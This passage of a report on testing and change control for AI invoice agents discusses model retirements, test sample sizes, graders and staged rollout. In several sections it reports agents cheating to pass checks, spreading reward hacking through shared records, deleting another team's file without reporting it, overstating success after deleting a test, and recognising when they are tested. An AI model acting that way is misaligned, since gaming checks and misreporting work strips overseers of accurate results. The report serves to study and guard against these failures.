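Administrators can also turn off computer use for a whole environment, which is Microsoft's term for a separate workspace with its own agents and data, and they can turn off the hosted browser for the entire organisation. These settings can keep an experiment away from the finance department, but they are too coarse to help a finance department that has decided to use the tool.

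Account permissions can limit an agent only as finely as the accounting system divides its roles. Computer use is most attractive for older systems that offer no other connection, and some of those may have a single role for all accounting staff. In that case the company can't give the agent access to the invoice form without also giving it access to the supplier records, and it would do better to have the agent only read and a bot do the typing.

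Even a system with finely divided permissions cannot restrict an agent to entering correct invoices. An agent with the right account can still type €84,000 instead of €48,000, whereas the bot copies the amount from the queue. Ordinary software can catch that error by comparing the saved entry with the approved invoice before payment.

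## Can a change to an agent be tested before release?

Suppose the company wants its invoice bot to enter a purchase order number as well. Under the change procedure described earlier, a developer adds the step, and a tester runs six invoices through the new version, one for each branch of the script. After approval, a colleague who did neither job moves it into live use. Eulerich and colleagues recommend that only people trained in change management do this, and they also recommend regular tests of important bots after release.

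The procedure works for a deterministic bot because the company starts the change and six runs cover the bot's six branches. Other organisations start many of the changes to an agent, and nobody has a list of its branches to test.

### What counts as a change

Someone can give the invoice agent the same task by adding a sentence to its prompt. This is less work than editing a script, but the sentence can affect steps unrelated to the new field. If an invoice has no purchase order number, the agent may now search the company's e-mail for one and read messages it would not otherwise have opened.

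The prompt is also only one of the things that can change an agent's behaviour.

| What changes | Example for the invoice agent | Who sets the date | Can the company test it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A new rule on purchase orders | The company | Yes |
| Tools and permissions | The payment tool accepts foreign currencies | The company or a software vendor | Usually |
| Model version | The supplier retires the current model | The model's supplier | Yes, within the notice period |
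| Settings | Staff shorten the model's reasoning to save money | The company, unless the supplier withdraws the setting | Usually |
| Supplier's surrounding software | A new safety filter | The model's supplier | No |
| Retrieved documents | A supplier sends an e-mail | Anyone who can write to the company | Only a sample of past ones |
| Memory | The agent stores a note on yesterday's work | The agent | Only if the company freezes the memory |
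| Connected services | The accounting system gets a new form | The service's supplier | If the supplier offers a preview |

A company can handle a new prompt or tool through its existing change procedure for bots. That procedure misses changes to the agent's documents and memory, because these happen without a change request, for example when an e-mail arrives.

An e-mail or a stored note can reasonably count as a change to an agent, because what an agent has read can matter as much as its instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and they could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even on a new problem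 with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

These were teams of agents. The invoice agent works mostly alone, but it does read its own notes. Suppose it once enters "0000" as a purchase order number to get past a required field, and the system stores a summary of that run as a success. Later runs may do the same, even though nobody has changed the prompt or the model. The company can prevent this by clearing the memory between releases, but that also deletes anything useful the agent had noted about suppliers.

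### Pinned versions and retirement dates

A company can stop a supplier from changing the model its agent uses by pinning the model, which means requesting one fixed version by name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model name since the 4.6 generation identifies a single snapshot, and an updated model gets a new name. Some other names switch to newer models, as OpenAI's "chat-latest" did on 24 November 2026, according to its *Changelog*. OpenAI says it will keep updating that model regularly and recommends its GPT-6.2 models for production use instead.

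A language model's behaviour can change greatly while its name stays the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Pinning fixes the model's weights, but Anthropic says that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change, and that such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour under the same model name. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists temperature among three settings removed from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026. Requests to that version that include these settings now fail. A company that approved its agent at a low temperature has to either stay on an older version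 of the interface, with an older model, or test the agent again without the setting.

A pinned version also has an end date. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but as little as two weeks for previews. It can also give less notice for safety or compliance reasons.

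| Model | Notice | Retirement | Time to test a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 days |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 22 April 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 92 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 182 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

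OpenAI does not explain why GPT-4.1 gets half as long as GPT-5.1. In April, Microsoft's Copilot Studio offered OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for computer use, and by the end of November neither developer still offered its model. Retirement also affects auditors, who can no longer use Anthropic's own service to repeat Průcha and colleagues' comparison of a UiPath bot with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.

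Companies that reach a model through another vendor may have less time to test a replacement. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* scheduled the removal of Claude Opus 4 from its data platform for 1 May, more than six weeks before Anthropic retired the model. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation software that workflows on the two retired Claude models would fail when they ran. Such a failure is inconvenient, but as with a bot's broken selector, the process stops and someone notices. If the vendor quietly substituted another model, an agent that pays invoices would keep paying them, though nobody had tested it with the new model.

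The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In the summer, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, which retires on 11 December. OpenAI has since switched to GPT-6.1 Sol, so a company that started testing promptly may have tested a model that OpenAI no longer recommends.

### How much a new model can change

The best evidence that replacing the model matters comes from tests that give different models the same tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents built on 20 different models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The two Gemini models differed this much even though they belong to the same generation and their reports appeared six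 days apart.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, the high end of the range. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. Cheating can fall substantially with an upgrade within a model family, as it did from 14.1% of runs for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5.

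Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so the estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The firm pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. A more important limitation for an accounts department is that the test measures cheating, not clerical errors such as misreading a due date.

A replacement model can also be better in one respect and worse in another. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection in Gray Swan's test, but Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, more than the seven best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that chose a model for its resistance to prompt injection could get one that cheats more often.

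### From pass or fail to a failure rate

After the purchase order change, a tester might run the agent on ten invoices and find no mistakes. Suppose the agent fails on a share $p$ of such invoices, independently each time. The chance of $n$ clean runs is then $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

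For ten clean runs, $p$ is about 0.26. An agent that got a quarter of its invoices wrong would still pass this test about once in 18 attempts.

| Clean runs, no failures | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If one run fails, the number of runs needed rises from 299 to 473. A 1% failure rate is also a lenient target, since a company that processes 20,000 invoices a month would accept up to 200 wrong ones.

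The test runs also have to use cases like the ones the company wants to know about. Running the agent 299 times on the same invoice tests only that invoice. A random sample of 299 invoices from last month tests the agent on the average invoice, which is probably complete and easy. If one invoice in 100 lacks bank details, the sample will contain about three of them. Even if the agent handles all three correctly, its failure rate on such invoices could be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). The agent has to improvise in these cases, so the company needs a separate sample of them.

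The bot's tester doesn't need such a sample, because every invoice with an unknown supplier goes through the same branch of the script. One clean run checks the steps that all of them will take. The clinic's slow-loading pages are an exception.

Often the company only wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one, and small differences are hard to detect. Suppose the current agent fails on three of 300 test invoices and the new one fails on six. Even if the two were equally reliable, the new version would have at least six of the nine failures about a quarter of the time.

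Kaplan proposes first running the unchanged model twice and comparing the results to see how much they differ by chance. A tester who then finds no change after an update also states how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan applied the method to two small open models that had been deliberately trained on harmful advice, so the results may not hold for a supplier's ordinary update. In an early run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change although two kinds clearly shifted. An agent's average score over all invoices could similarly hide a new weakness on credit notes.

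One of Kaplan's models reasons before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until 90% of its training examples were harmful, but with reasoning off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A company that tests its agent with full reasoning and later shortens the reasoning to save money is running an untested version.

### What the runs cost

At $0.28 and 203 seconds per run, the figures from Průcha and colleagues' invoice exercise, 299 runs would cost about $84 and take about 17 hours in sequence, or much less in parallel. For six kinds of invoice, the company would need 1,794 runs, 299 for each kind, at a cost of about $500.

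Checking the results costs more than running the tests. If a person spends five minutes on each result, the 1,794 runs take about 150 hours to check. With one change a month, that is about 1,800 hours a year, or a full-time job. Cheaper models reduce the cost of running the tests but not the cost of checking the results.

Few companies will run the full test every time they edit a sentence of the prompt. They could run it only for a new model or a new tool, and use a smaller test for prompt changes. They could also combine several changes into one release, although if the release fails, the tester won't know which change was responsible. A payment tool that looks up the account itself also reduces the testing needed, because the agent can no longer choose the wrong account.

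### Evaluation sets and graders

An evaluation set is a fixed collection of test cases on which the company scores an agent before and after a change. For the invoice agent, each case might consist of an invoice, a prepared copy of the accounting system, a few e-mails and the correct outcome. The set should include complete invoices, duplicates, credit notes, missing bank details and at least a few forged letters. Staff can add any case that the live agent gets wrong.

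A test set becomes less useful if developers adjust the prompt until every case passes, because the agent may then do well on those cases and no better on new ones. IBM's researchers faced this problem because they wrote each policy to correct failures on their test tasks. A company can keep part of the test set away from the developers and use that part only for the release decision.

An organization should also keep its own copy of its tests. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers stored and ran such tests, to shut down on 30 November 2026, and advised customers to move to another tool. It set the same date for prompts that customers had stored with it as reusable objects, and advised moving them into the application's own code, where an ordinary change procedure would cover them.

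Ordinary code can mark some test results by comparing the saved account, amount and date with the correct ones, and it makes the same comparison every time. Code can't easily judge whether a message to a supplier was accurate and polite, so companies often use another model for that. The second model removes most of the 150 hours of checking, but it makes errors of its own.

Suppose the grader misses one failure in five. A test result that puts the failure rate below 1% then shows only that the true rate is below about 1.25%. If the grader also wrongly fails 2% of good runs, it will report about six failures in 299 runs of a faultless agent, and someone has to read all six. The company can estimate both error rates by having a person mark a sample of the same runs, including some that the grader passed.

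NIST, the US standards agency, used an automated review to search records of agents' test runs for cheating. In some runs, an agent had solved the task with information that the test was not supposed to make available, so it scored well without doing the intended work. People confirmed each case that the review found, but NIST cautions that the review may have missed others.

Graders shouldn't rely on the agent's own summary either. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, which makes a tool for analysing agents' records. In about 2% of them, the agent severely overstated its success. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted a test it could not convert. Ten test runs would miss a behaviour that occurs in 2% of runs about 82% of the time, and a tester would need 149 runs for a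 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Kaplan points out that an imperfect grader can still detect a change, because its biases cancel if they are the same before and after. But it will miss a change that it can't judge, such as a new agent's failure to recognise a forged letter that the grader can't recognise either. The comparison also requires the same grader before and after, and the grader is usually a hosted model with its own retirement date.

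### When the agent recognises the test

The calculations above assume that the agent behaves in tests as it will in live use, but many models can tell the two apart. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and agent runs, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models which was which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest in its family.

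*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of any of the six models in the study.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether they behave differently when they do. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found little difference in behaviour when reasoning models said that they were being tested. In Kaplan's own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests gave results similar to the others. But Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

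A model that recognises it is being tested could score better or worse than it would in live use. It might follow the rules more carefully, or it might break them because it treats a simulation as having no consequences. If the invoice agent recognised half of its tests and made no mistakes in those, a live failure rate of 2% would appear as 1% in testing. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

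When an agent processes invoices, its ability to recognise a test probably affects whether it follows rules more than whether it reads invoices accurately. There is no obvious reason for a model to misread an amount only when the money is real, but it might skip an approval step only when the context suggests that nobody is checking. The company can make its tests harder to recognise by replaying last month's real invoices in a copy of the accounting system, instead of inventing invoices with round sums and supplier names like "Test Supplier Ltd".

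### Staged release and rollback

Live invoices are the most realistic test, so a company can release a change gradually and monitor the results. Bain describes a sequence that starts with synthetic data, then has the agent work alongside people, and then moves to a small pilot group before the wider release. In the second stage, the invoice agent could propose payments while staff keep making them, and the company would compare the agent's proposals with the staff's payments.

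If the new version handles 5% of 20,000 monthly invoices, it processes 1,000 a month, and a month without errors puts the failure rate below about 0.3%. This takes far less work than preparing 1,000 test cases. But this method counts only the errors that someone detects, and a payment to a forger may go unnoticed until the real supplier asks for its money.

Bain also recommends automatic rollback, in which the platform returns to the previous version when errors pass a set threshold. It says of an untested rollback that "at best, it's a hope". A company can easily restore an old prompt if it kept a copy, but it can restore an old model only until the supplier retires it. A company that switches models on the last day of the notice period therefore cannot go back. Whoever rolls back an agent also needs to restore its memory, or the old version will read what the new version stored. Rollback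 does not reverse payments the agent has already made.

The company can't release a change in stages if it arrives without notice, such as a new safety filter at the supplier, so it can only keep testing. Suppose it runs 50 cases from its evaluation set every week and raises an alarm at three failures. If the failure rate jumps from 1% to 10%, the alarm has about an 89% chance of going off in the first week. If the rate only doubles to 2%, the chance is about 8%, and the extra wrong invoices could continue for months.

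### What UiPath documents and what it claims

RPA vendors have begun to sell help with these changes. UiPath's *Govern every AI agent, model, and action on one trusted control plane* describes a platform that identifies which workflows depend on a model when its supplier announces its retirement, a simple look-up that is useful to any company with dozens of agents. The platform also uses "behavioral baselines" to validate every model before promotion, meaning before customers' agents can use it. These baselines could be very valuable, but UiPath does not specify how many cases a baseline contains, what they test or how large a difference stops a promotion, so customers cannot judge how thorough the validation is.

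UiPath is certified under AIUC-1, a standard for the security and reliability of AI agents. According to UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification*, Schellman was the auditor, and outside testers examined UiPath's agents, its document-reading software and its assistant Autopilot. The tests covered more than 2,000 scenarios, including prompt injection, data leaks and misuse of tools. Technical tests continue every quarter, and the standard is also updated quarterly.

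An outside audit with repeated tests is better evidence than a vendor's own assurance. However, UiPath was a founding technical contributor to the standard, and its announcement gives no failure rates. If the products had passed 2,000 comparable scenarios without a failure, the failure rate would be below about 0.15%. But the scenarios cover several products and kinds of risk, so the sample for each is smaller.

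The certificate covers UiPath's products, not the invoice agent that a customer builds with them. The test did not include the customer's own prompt, tools or documents. The quarterly test schedule also does not match the model suppliers' retirement dates, since Anthropic can announce and complete a model's retirement in the three months between two rounds of tests.
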